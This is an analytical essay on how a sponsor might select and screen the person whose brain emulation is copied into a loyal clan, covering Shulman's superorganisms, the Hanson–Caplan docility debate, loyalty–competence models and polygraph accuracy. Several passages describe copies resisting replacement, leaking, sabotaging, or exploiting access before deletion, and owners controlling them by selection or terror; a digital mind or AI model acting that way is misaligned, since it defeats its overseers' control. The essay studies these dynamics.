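# Choosing and Screening the Person Behind a Loyal Clan of Brain Emulations

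## What is a copy clan, and why does the choice of one person matter so much?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain finely enough to capture its cells and their connections, then use the scan to build a computer model, called an emulation, that thinks and acts as that person would. Nobody has made an emulation of a human being. If somebody did, its owner could copy it cheaply, like any other file, and run as many copies as the available computers could support.

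The template is the person whose brain the engineers scan, and the word also covers the saved emulation from which later copies start. A copy clan is all the copies that descend from one template. A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation at one moment. Its owner can restart it any number of times, and every restart wakes with the same memories, mood and intentions, without knowing what the other restarts have done. The sponsor pays for the scan, chooses the template and expects the copies to serve them. A government might want clerks, police officers and soldiers. A firm might want engineers who never leave for a competitor, and a religious or political movement might want organisers who never lose faith.

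The sponsor's plan depends on the difference between a simulation and an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008, in which a simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation gives them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a model that only imitated a loyal person might behave well in the situations its training data covered, but nobody could say what it would do when offered a bribe or caught up in a coup. An emulation ought to carry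 over whatever in the person's brain produced the loyalty.

To map a brain's wiring today, researchers remove the brain after death, fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Unless the method changes, the sponsor will lose the living person when it copies them, so it has to learn anything it wants to know from them beforehand.

### How far brain emulation has come

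Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The largest whole-brain map so far, described in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord and took 44 person-years of labour. As of 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported, several teams had imaged the brains of larval zebrafish and were still tracing the neurons, while the largest mouse and human samples mapped at this resolution were about one cubic millimetre each. In the human sample, people had fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 identified cells; a human brain has 86 billion neurons. A connectome is also not enough to reproduce a working brain. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains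 in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that it gives the number of connections between neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each one, and the electrical properties of the cells. Nor had anyone recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, which modellers need in order to check their work.

Claims to have gone further deserve caution. In early 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington then trained a simulated worm's nervous system to make the same kind of virtual fly body walk. Since a worm's nervous system could also produce convincing fly behaviour, the video was poor evidence that Eon had uploaded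 a fly. Eon's head of engineering acknowledged that his model was not "a full blown copy of a fly". A sponsor would face the same difficulty with higher stakes, since a copy that behaves like the template could still lack the part of the template that the sponsor paid for. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their survey.

Shulman, whose argument comes next, wrote in 2010 that human emulation might be feasible by mid-century, taking the date from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Newer forecasts are no more precise. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) gives estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and "a few decades" for a human one. The leader of the 2025 survey gives the same rough answer in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* and points to falling costs. In 2023 the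 Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that human checking for a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion; the survey leader now sees a path to the whole map for $100 million in about five years. These timelines come from people who work on emulation and want it to happen, so they may be too early. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a more modest effort that still has five years of data collection ahead and faces doubts about its feasibility.

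### Why copies that accept deletion would be so productive

The case for wanting a clan comes from Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a short paper for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In an Oxford talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to social insects and the cells of a body.

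Copies of a selfish man would each be selfish and want to go on living, so being copied from the same person does not by itself make a clan a superorganism. Shulman's argument is about what a sponsor gains if the copies do not mind being deleted.

The simplest gain comes from running emulations only at their best. People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, and they stop working when they sleep. An emulation's owner could save its state regularly and find the moment of peak performance. For each short job, the owner would start a copy from that moment and delete it when the job was done, freeing the computer for the next copy. For longer work, the owner would save one copy after it had learned the material, then have new copies of it do the rest in short pieces. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour or so.

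To illustrate with invented numbers (not Shulman's), suppose a person works eight hours in twenty-four, at half their peak pace on average. A day of computer time spent running that person continuously yields four peak hours of work. The same day spent running fresh copies yields nearly twenty-four, about six times as much. The gain would be smaller in work where experience builds up from day to day, because deleting a copy also deletes what it learned, such as the concessions a negotiator made last week. The studies Shulman cites on sleep loss, long hospital shifts and rest breaks concern living people. They support the premise that performance varies, but they don't show how much of a job can be split into pieces short enough to finish at peak performance.

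Shulman puts more weight on training, because its gains accumulate. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, start the next round from the best performers and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but an occasional one to help. Some of the lessons would transfer to other people's emulations, and some would work only on copies of the same person. After years of experiments on one person's copies, any other candidate would start far behind because of the lessons that don't transfer, and the sponsor would find it hard to switch.

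Copies started from one saved state also begin with the same motives, so a sponsor who has good reason to trust one has good reason to trust the others, at least at the start. Shulman adds that a sponsor could test copies more thoroughly than any person, and that copies willing to be deleted after a limited time would be gone before experience changed their values. A group with reliably shared aims can do things that otherwise need contracts and courts. For example, members of a clan with valuable know-how could limit how many copies they made of themselves to keep their wages from collapsing, without any law requiring it. A government could fill its army, civil service and police with copies of one saved state.

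All of this involves deleting copies on an enormous scale. A sponsor that owned the computers could delete unwilling copies as easily as willing ones, but Shulman argues that emulations concerned for themselves would rather escape. A copy that handles the sponsor's secrets and expects to be deleted by evening has a strong reason to use its access while it can. So even a sponsor that controls the hardware needs a template whose character makes its copies willing to be deleted.

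Shulman offers several reasons why someone might be willing to have their copies deleted, and says it does not matter which one they hold. Some people believe that survival depends on psychological continuity. On that view, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's saved state is like waking after an evening one cannot remember. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey is weak evidence of willingness, because the philosophers risked nothing by answering and, as Shulman notes, the question concerns a successor and not sibling copies living at the same time. Devotion is another possible reason. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country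 once might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies took up her projects and commitments.

Shulman expects competition to make superorganisms dominate any unregulated market. As long as an emulation can earn more than it costs to rent a computer, owners will make more copies, until wages fall to the cost of running one. At that point, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. Countries that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind countries that did not. This argument depends on many assumptions about cheap copying, open markets and weak regulation, and Shulman calls the paper "a very brief sketch".

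Members of a superorganism are faithful to aims they share with one another, but the definition doesn't require those to be the aims of whoever paid for the scan. In Shulman's evolutionary story, the market selects the winning clan after the fact, and it selects for productivity. A sponsor who wants a clan to share their aims has to ensure that in advance, by choosing the right person to scan.

### One choice, repeated in every copy

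An ordinary employer doesn't have to be right about any single person, because it hires many people and can dismiss those who turn out lazy or dishonest. Its employees also have different faults, so they catch many of each other's. If one clerk is careless with figures, another notices. A clan lacks this protection because any fault the sponsor missed in the template, such as a grudge, a weakness for flattery or a blind spot about money, is present in every copy from the day it starts work. If one applicant in a hundred is secretly disloyal, an employer with a million staff has about ten thousand disloyal employees, while a sponsor with a million copies has either none or a million.

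Copying one person so many times justifies spending a great deal on the choice. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from the emulation literature. A firm that hires a million people and spends $1,000 checking each of them spends $1 billion. A sponsor planning to run a million copies could spend the same amount per worker and have $1 billion for choosing one person. It could follow a group of finalists for years and talk to everyone who had known them. Small differences between finalists would matter too. If one of them would do one percent more work than the runner-up, a million copies would add the output of ten thousand extra workers.

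Spending more on screening helps only as far as tests can tell a loyal person from a convincing actor, and their accuracy may level off long before the budget runs out. The role also attracts the wrong applicants, because someone who wants a million copies of himself inside a ministry has a strong reason to apply and to fake loyalty to it.

A clan has one advantage over a normal workforce in finding mistakes. A sponsor who catches one copy stealing learns something about every other copy, because they all started from the same saved state, whereas an employer who catches a thief learns little about the thief's colleagues. This helps more if the first copy to go wrong acts alone and over something small.

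For humanity's sake, Shulman advises choosing, testing and training the first emulations carefully so that they turn out benevolent. A sponsor would use the same methods to get copies that serve the sponsor, whose interests can conflict with humanity's. Can a sponsor find a template whose copies will be loyal and stay loyal? And would finding one be safe for the sponsor and for everyone else?

Very little writing addresses either question directly, so most of the evidence on finding loyal people must come from those who already look for them, such as security vetters and recruiters for armed groups, and from research on how stable a person's character is. If the search succeeds, safety becomes a more pressing question. A clan that obeys its sponsor completely will carry out whatever the sponsor decides, and a clan devoted to the sponsor's cause may conclude that the sponsor has betrayed that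 cause.

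## Which traits would a sponsor want, and could one person have them all?

The work the emulations would do is the best guide to the traits a sponsor would want. A ministry might, for example, run ten thousand copies of one clerk to check tax returns. The copies would handle private information with little supervision. Each morning the ministry would start them all from the same saved state, and each evening it would delete them.

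Other people would pay for what these copies see, and nobody can watch ten thousand of them closely, so the ministry wants commitment, meaning a settled attachment to whatever the copies serve that holds when no one is checking. It wants emotional stability because every copy wakes up knowing that the scan killed the body it remembers and that it will be gone by evening, and if the template is prone to panic, every copy will be too. It wants competence because every copy shares the template's level of skill, and low self-interest because that makes copies hard to bribe or frighten. It also wants readiness for copying and deletion, which overlaps with low self-interest but isn't the same, since a generous man may still find the idea of a duplicate unbearable.

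This list comes from reasoning about the work, since there are no emulated workers to study. Each trait also has a price.

| Trait | What the sponsor gains | What it costs the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Copies keep secrets and follow the purpose of an order when nobody is watching | Copies may resist when the sponsor's policy departs from what they are committed to |
| Emotional stability | Copies cope with waking as copies, with isolation and with pressure, and behave more predictably | A very calm person may be slow to raise an alarm |
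| Competence | More work from the same computers | Able copies are better judges of when a betrayal would succeed, and rivals would pay more for them |
| Low self-interest | Outsiders' bribes and threats have little hold | The sponsor's own rewards and threats have little hold either |
| Readiness for copying and deletion | The sponsor can start a fresh copy for every job, and copies have little reason to escape | Deletion no longer works as a threat, and few people qualify |

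Employers control ordinary staff with pay, promotion and the fear of losing them. Copies chosen for caring little about themselves would respond weakly to these incentives, and a sponsor cannot use deletion to frighten a copy that has already accepted it. The sponsor would therefore depend almost entirely on the copies' commitment, so what they are committed to matters a great deal.

### Loyal to what?

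Suppose a party wins power by promising land reform and staffs the land registry and the police with copies of one devoted supporter. Five years later, the party's leader drops the reform and makes a deal with the landowners. How the copies respond depends on what the supporter was loyal to.

Copies loyal to the leader would carry out a new policy immediately. They become a problem only when the party replaces him, because they may keep taking his orders. Copies loyal to an institution, such as the party or the state, would check whether the decision came through the proper channels. If it did, they would apply it whether they liked it or not, and they would work for the leader's successor on the same terms. They would also refuse an order that the leader had no authority to give.

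Copies loyal to land reform would see the deal as a betrayal. They might work slowly, leak the deal to the newspapers or look for another party to serve. The more sincere their commitment, the worse this would be for the sponsor. Copies loyal to the clan would care mainly about how the deal affected other copies. They would apply either policy as long as the party kept running them, but they would resist any policy that came with a plan to replace them with copies of someone else.

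The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman's paper on superorganisms in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. One reader commented that copies who all believed the individual was paramount would gain nothing from sharing that value. The commenter suggests that a superorganism needs members who put the needs of the group, as expressed by a particular chain of command, above their own lives. This is loyalty to an institution, and it looks like the safest kind for a sponsor who expects to change its mind, though it is also the least convenient kind for a leader who wants to break the rules.

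Most people's loyalties are mixed, which makes them hard to read. Someone who has been a party member for thirty years may admire the leader, the party and the programme, and nobody, including him, needs to know which he would put first until they conflict. A sponsor would want to find that out before scanning him.

### Why a copy might accept deletion

The reasons Shulman gives for why an emulation might accept deletion, outlined earlier, suit different kinds of work and imply different degrees of loyalty to the sponsor.

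One trait is a broad view of personal survival. Shulman takes it from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is a relation between mental states, which he called Relation R, rather than being the same person. Relation R has two parts. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday or carrying out a plan made last week. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links, like the chain that joins an old woman to the child she no longer remembers being.

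A copy might start at nine in the morning and face deletion at five. The copy that starts from the same saved state the next morning will share everything in its mind except those eight hours, so someone who thinks like Parfit may feel that little is lost. But no later copy will remember the day, and the person has to accept a link between the two copies that runs only through the saved state. That is easier to accept after an hour's work than after a year in which the copy has made friends and learned a trade, so this motive fits short jobs best. It also doesn't imply loyalty to anyone. A thief who held the view could steal from the sponsor, hide the money for his other copies and face deletion calmly.

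A soldier's patriotism works differently, because the soldier can believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway. The reason for the deaths in Shulman's example matters more than their number, since each copy dies only once. Soldiers who accept death usually do so in a war, for comrades or for a country in danger, and someone who would die to stop an invasion might not die to save the ministry some computer time. Shulman also assumed that other copies would carry on the soldier's work, so the sponsor has to keep running the clan or lose the copies' consent.

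Shulman's third candidate is a consequentialist, someone who judges every act by the total good it brings about. She endorses being replaced by another copy that would do more good with the same computer, even if she has no special view of survival or attachment to a country. But she will judge the sponsor by the same standard, so a sponsor whose orders did harm could expect her to work against it.

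Shulman thinks the best candidates would combine productivity, views about identity and values, so a sponsor might find someone who is moderately strong on all three but extreme on none. He also thinks training could strengthen the motive after the scan, and that even a fairly selfish template would have reason to agree to it. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two copies, B and C. She cares about both equally, so she does best if B and C care about each other as much as she cares about them. She therefore has a selfish reason to want training that makes her copies less selfish towards each other. This training would produce loyalty within the clan, which a sponsor may or may not find useful.

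In his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, Scott Alexander expects that some emulations won't mind being deleted and will volunteer for the jobs that require it. This sorting might happen in an open market without any sponsor choosing, but a sponsor with a single template can't count on it, because every copy starts with the same attitude.

Agreeing to be copied is different from accepting deletion as a copy. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson argued that if many people would agree to have copies made on low wages, nobody would need to search hard for willing ones. Another participant replied that egoists who do not identify with their copies would agree most easily, with little assurance about how the copies would fare. Their consent is less useful to a sponsor than it seems, because the copies inherit the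 egoism. If a man agrees because he thinks the copy won't be him, his copy will still care about himself and will be the one living under the terms.

### Altruists, zealots and docile people

Three candidates who refuse a large bribe from a sponsor would get the same score on a test of self-interest, even if they refuse for different reasons. One might refuse because other people would suffer if she took it, another because she cares far more about the cause than about anything she could buy, and the third because she does what she is told and someone told her not to take bribes.

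The altruist, the zealot and the docile candidate differ in which orders they would refuse. The altruist cares about people's welfare, including strangers', so she would refuse to fire on a crowd. The zealot might fire, because her commitment overrides compassion as well as greed, but she would refuse to make peace with the people in it. The docile candidate would probably carry out both orders, since she has few purposes of her own, but she might also obey an intruder who had stolen the sponsor's passwords. A sponsor that wants obedient copies therefore also has to ask how they will decide whom to obey.

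Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks sponsors would choose docile people. In the Econlib review of Hanson's book that began their dispute, he pointed out that Hanson predicts what emulations will do from what people usually do, yet also assumes that only a tiny, hand-picked group will ever be copied. Caplan asked why the owners wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint.

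Caplan (2016) later argued that most people will not regard emulations as human, so the law will not protect them. In his account, people will at first control which brains they copy and the conditions the copies wake up in, and self-interest will guide their choices. Owners can select for docile personalities. They can also run a few dozen copies under threat to learn exactly how well a template can work, then hold every other copy to that standard. Because the owners will in effect have bred emulations for docility, as farmers breed animals, Caplan sees little danger of organised rebellion. On Econlib (2016) he argued that docile people are economically preferable because an owner need not spend anything on frightening them into compliance. American slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he thinks choosing the right brain to scan would achieve the same result more quickly.

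Caplan would expect owners to use terror where selection falls short. In an Econlib exchange with Hanson, he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death, could not leave, and built the bomb rapidly. Many scientists elsewhere have worked fast without such threats, so this one example cannot show how much the terror added. Terror also conflicts with Shulman's method, because it depends on workers fearing for themselves. A sponsor who had chosen copies that don't mind deletion could threaten them only with pain.

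In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that employees in rich countries now accept more explicit ranking than most foragers or farmers would have. All of these people are or were recognisably human. But he denies that taking these traits to an extreme would be profitable. He thinks the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and threats don't get good work out of such people.

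In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says he used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive while writing the book, and none claimed that robot-like workers did best. He asked Caplan to cite some that did. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply there to Scott Alexander's review, Hanson adds some reasons. Breaks make people more productive however motivated they are, a wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and workers who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to those who look after their relationships.

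His most useful evidence for a sponsor concerns personality. Psychologists commonly describe personality along five broad dimensions, including neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and distress), agreeableness and openness to new ideas. In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that docility is classed in this scheme as part of "passivity", along with being submissive, dependent and pliant. Passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism, somewhat with agreeableness, and negatively with openness. If that is right, docile people are on average more anxious than others, and a sponsor will find fewer people who are both docile and emotionally stable than if the two traits were unrelated.

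Hanson also read about slave prices in the American South and how firms choose employees, and concluded that docility gets little emphasis in either literature. This evidence is weaker than he suggests. He found no direct data on docility in slaves, and the same price records show that buyers paid more for slaves sold with a guarantee against running away, which is close to paying for docility.

The studies of employees have a different weakness, which Caplan himself raised, in that their subjects were free to quit. The studies also measure output, so they are little use to a sponsor staffing a presidential guard, who cares more about one betrayal than about a 10% gain in output. A sponsor staffing a design office might well follow Hanson, since a dull template would harm its work far more than a stubborn one would.

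Supervision would be difficult in Caplan's scheme as well. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's five steps, points out that emulations may run much faster than people. If a human owner checked on them once a day, ordinary workers would experience three or four years between checks, and the top managers perhaps thousands. Emulations working that long without instructions would need initiative and judgement, but a sponsor who had selected hard for obedience would have selected against those traits.

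Both economists agree that much depends on the choice of person. Caplan wrote that Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on his site Bet On It, Caplan checked statements from five random pages of Hanson's book. One of his recurring objections was that emulations would mainly be upset by doing a bad job for their human creators. Hanson counted 12 disagreements in 19 usable judgements, and thought half of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be robot-like.

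### Why able subordinates are riskier

Rulers have long had to choose between trustworthy subordinates and competent ones. "Dictators and Their Viziers", a paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this choice mathematically. In his 2013 Moscow Times article *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, Sonin calls it a "toy model", useful for seeing how something works but not for precise forecasts.

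In the model, a dictator employs a vizier, and an enemy, who may be strong or weak, tries to recruit the vizier into a plot. An able vizier can judge the enemy's strength and so knows when he would gain from betraying the dictator, but a mediocre one stays loyal because he can't judge it, which makes joining any plot a gamble with his life. Dictators, especially weak ones, therefore have reason to hire mediocre people.

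Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot succeeds 30 percent of the time if the vizier helps. Success is worth 150 to him, staying loyal is worth 40, and execution after a failed plot is worth −100. A vizier who cannot judge plotters expects 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 100 = −25 from joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can judge them perfectly joins only the 30 percent of plots that will succeed, because success is worth more to him than loyalty.

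A sponsor wants the most capable template it can find, which seems risky. But the model's vizier is self-interested, and in principle a sponsor can avoid the risk by choosing someone who isn't. I expect this to work only partly.

Bribing a copy devoted to a cause is useless, but if the copy decides that the sponsor has gone wrong, its ability helps it choose when to act. The threat of execution, which restrains the mediocre vizier, also stops working. If he did not mind being executed, he would expect 0.3 × 150 = 45 from joining any plot and 40 from staying loyal, so he would gain by joining even if he were not clever. A copy that accepts deletion is in the same position whenever it wants something the plot would bring, whether for its cause or for the rest of the clan.

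Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the subordinate chooses how loyal to be and that choice determines the dictator's chances of survival. An able subordinate can expect to do better under the next ruler than a less able one would, so he has less reason to protect the current ruler. This reasoning applies with more force to emulations. A rival who obtained a single copy of an outstanding engineer could duplicate it into a whole workforce, and so could afford to offer that copy almost anything.

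Evidence on real subordinates comes from Argentina. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2019) explain why people spy, torture and kill for a regime by career pressure rather than sadism, fanaticism or coercion. They argue that officers with poor records have little hope of promotion in the regular forces, but can save their careers by doing the secret police's unpleasant work. Using data on all 4,287 officers who served under the Argentine regime between 1975 and 1983, they compared secret police agents with the whole pool of possible recruits. Weak performers under career pressure were more likely to join.

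*Making a Career in Dictatorship*, a later book by the same two researchers, uses the careers of 15,000 Argentine officers. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), where Scharpf works, it traces both repression and coups to officers' fear that their careers are stalling. So the career pressure that makes officers willing to carry out a regime's repression can also turn them against the regime.

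The large set of career records comes from Argentina alone, though the book adds case studies of officers in Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Jawara's Gambia. An officer's willingness to do brutal work also doesn't show that he would resist a bribe. For a sponsor, the main difficulty is that the method doesn't carry over to copies. A copy due to be deleted at five o'clock has no career to save, and running a million copies of a mediocre officer would waste the sponsor's freedom to choose whom to copy. The nearest equivalent would be to promise the clan more computers for good service, but that would motivate only copies that cared about the clan.

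Hanson suspects that loyalty trades off against ability even when nothing tempts people to betray. In his reply to Shulman, he argues that genetic and cultural evolution have shaped people for a very long time to fit into strongly loyal teams. If people could have become more loyal without losing anything else, they already would have, so pushing minds closer to the ideal of a "borg" (a hive-minded cyborg from *Star Trek*) would probably reduce some other trait, such as mental agility.

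The argument applies more to altering minds than to choosing them. People already vary in loyalty, so a sponsor can pick an unusually loyal person without altering anyone. Such people may be less agile on average, but Hanson offers no measurement of this. He reports a link between docility and low openness, which gives his argument some support, but docility is only one source of loyalty. He also doubts that a sponsor needs devotion, since copies could agree to contracts before they are created.

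His other objection to Shulman affects the search more directly. The copy with the best average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Because competence varies by task, a sponsor that wanted surgeons, soldiers and tax clerks might do better with three templates, but it would then need to find three people it could trust.

### How many people would qualify?

A rough calculation can show how rare the right person might be. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the emulation literature. Suppose the sponsor can search ten million people, about the adult population of a medium-sized country, and scores each on commitment, emotional stability, competence and low self-interest. Suppose also that the traits are independent, so a high score on one does not make a high score on another more or less likely.

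The share of people in the top 5 percent on all four traits is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about six in a million, which is about 62 people in a country of ten million. If the sponsor insists on the top 1 percent on all four, the share falls to one in a hundred million, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that anyone in the country qualifies. If the sponsor settles for the top 5 percent but also requires readiness for copying and deletion, and one person in twenty has enough of it, about three of the 62 remain.

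Real traits are not independent, and fairly small correlations change these numbers a lot. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and each pair of the four traits has a moderate correlation of 0.3, as might happen if conscientious people tended to be both steadier and more committed. Then about 5,700 people are in the top 5 percent on all four, and about 150 are in the top 1 percent. Negative correlations shrink the list instead. If the four traits are independent except for a correlation of −0.3 between commitment and competence, as Hanson's remark about mental agility might suggest, the 62 people become about 11.

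How these traits correlate depends on which kind of low self-interest the sponsor wants. Hanson's evidence on neuroticism suggests that docile people tend to be less emotionally stable, but there is no such reason to expect altruists to be unstable.

The pool of candidates also shrinks because the scan may kill the person. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues against Caplan that if the first scans destroy the brain, either the first people scanned regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. Neither case fits Caplan's picture, in which owners can treat copies as they like. If a template expected a good life and woke to find that copies were deleted daily, every copy would share the grievance. A sponsor that scanned somebody by force could hardly expect loyalty.

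Hanson expects the first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be promising young children. A child might become a capable worker, but has no record of loyalty for a sponsor to examine.

If one person in a thousand would volunteer for such a scan, ten million people yield ten thousand volunteers. If the traits are independent, the expected number of volunteers in the top 5 percent on all four is 0.06. But volunteers would not be a random sample. The risk of death would help the sponsor by putting off egoists who would consent only because they don't identify with their copies. The scan would attract people with strong convictions, people who believe they would survive as software, and people who are dying anyway. It might also attract people in despair, or people who like the idea of there being a million of them.

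If candidates with all four traits volunteered at ten times the ordinary rate, the expected number would still be only 0.6. With correlations of 0.3 and the ordinary rate, it would be about six. If the sponsor lowered its standards to the top fifth on each trait, about 16 of the ten thousand volunteers would qualify even if the traits were independent. A template who was good on every trait but outstanding on none may be the best a sponsor could realistically find. All these counts assume the sponsor can measure the traits without error.

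## How well do today's tests detect disloyalty and bad character?

No test measures loyalty without error. Most tests in use measure something else, such as whether a person is lying, how likely he is to steal from an employer, or whether his past contains anything alarming. Governments and employers have relied on these tests for decades, so there is a good deal of evidence on how often they are wrong, all of it about living people. The calculations below that apply this evidence to a sponsor are illustrative and don't come from the emulation literature.

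### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges from the chart whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence for using polygraphs to screen government staff, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

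The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, most of them weaker than it wanted. All 57 tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime staged by the researchers. Among people who had not trained to beat the test, examiners distinguished liars from truth-tellers at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

Screening is harder, because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about. An honest official who is asked whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may remember something he let slip to his wife and react strongly. A truthful person who is afraid of being disbelieved may react as a liar would. The committee therefore expected polygraphs to be less accurate in screening than in the studies, and concluded that federal agencies could not justify relying on them to screen employees.

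To show why, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The committee thought 0.90 was better than polygraphs achieve in practice. An agency must also decide how suspicious a chart has to look to count as a fail, so the committee calculated the results for a strict threshold and a lenient one.

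| Setting and result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Strict: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Lenient: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Lenient: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Everyone tested | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

A loyal employee who fails is a false positive, and a spy who passes is a false negative. The strict setting catches eight of the ten spies, but it also fails 1,598 loyal employees, so more than 199 of every 200 people who fail are loyal. The lenient setting produces only 39 false positives but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

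These results are so poor mainly because spies are rare. The base rate, meaning the share of people tested who have the trait, is one in a thousand here. If the agency gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the setting. The National Research Council committee calculated that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per spy caught far more than the test's accuracy does. It believed the real base rate of serious spying was very low. The FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents it had employed in its history.

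In practice, several agencies seemed to use lenient polygraph settings. The Defense Department reported that 290 of its 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3 percent, produced a significant response or useful information. The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, the major spy inside the FBI, could have taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying and probably not been detected before doing considerable damage, even without trying to beat them. It worried that officials regarded anyone who passed as cleared. The CIA had the opposite problem. At one point it had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

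A sponsor looking for a template has an easier task than these agencies in one respect, because it needs only one loyal person. It can use the strict setting and lose little by rejecting 1,606 people. If it then picked at random from the 8,394 who passed, its chance of picking a spy would be about one in 4,200, compared with one in 1,000 without testing and about one in 1,245 with the lenient setting.

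However, the role would attract infiltrators, which would raise the share of disloyal candidates. If one finalist in ten were disloyal, one in 39 of those who passed at the strict setting would still be disloyal. Infiltrators would also have the most reason to prepare for the test. The committee found that people can deliberately alter every bodily response the polygraph measures, and it was especially concerned about spies with the resources to learn how.

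The sponsor also wants someone with rare virtues, and their rarity makes such people hard to find by testing. Earlier arithmetic suggested that about 62 people in a country of ten million might be in the top 5 percent on all four traits the sponsor wants. Suppose a test for those traits were as accurate as the imaginary polygraph on its strict setting, passing 80 percent of the suitable people and 16 percent of everyone else. About 50 of the 62 would pass, along with 1.6 million unsuitable people, so only one in 32,000 of those who passed would be suitable.

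### How well integrity tests predict theft and other misconduct

Many employers give job applicants questionnaires called integrity tests. Some ask directly about attitudes to theft and about past dishonesty. Others look like ordinary personality tests and measure traits such as reliability and conscientiousness.

Researchers measure how well a test works with a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and what the test is meant to predict. A coefficient of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they predict the outcome perfectly. Even a respectable coefficient allows many mistakes. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve and the coefficient is 0.39, someone in the top half on the test has a 63 percent chance of being in the better-behaved half of the workforce. If it is 0.13, the chance is 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for someone picked at random.

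*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), a report for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, combined 665 of these coefficients, covering more than 576,000 data points. The findings appeared in a journal article in 1993. Critics objected that much of the evidence came from the companies that sell the tests. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) therefore repeated the analysis with 104 studies that met professional standards, about half of them by people who did not publish tests. Both analyses adjusted their coefficients upwards to allow for errors in measuring conduct.

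| What the test had to predict | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct of all kinds | 0.47 | 0.32 |
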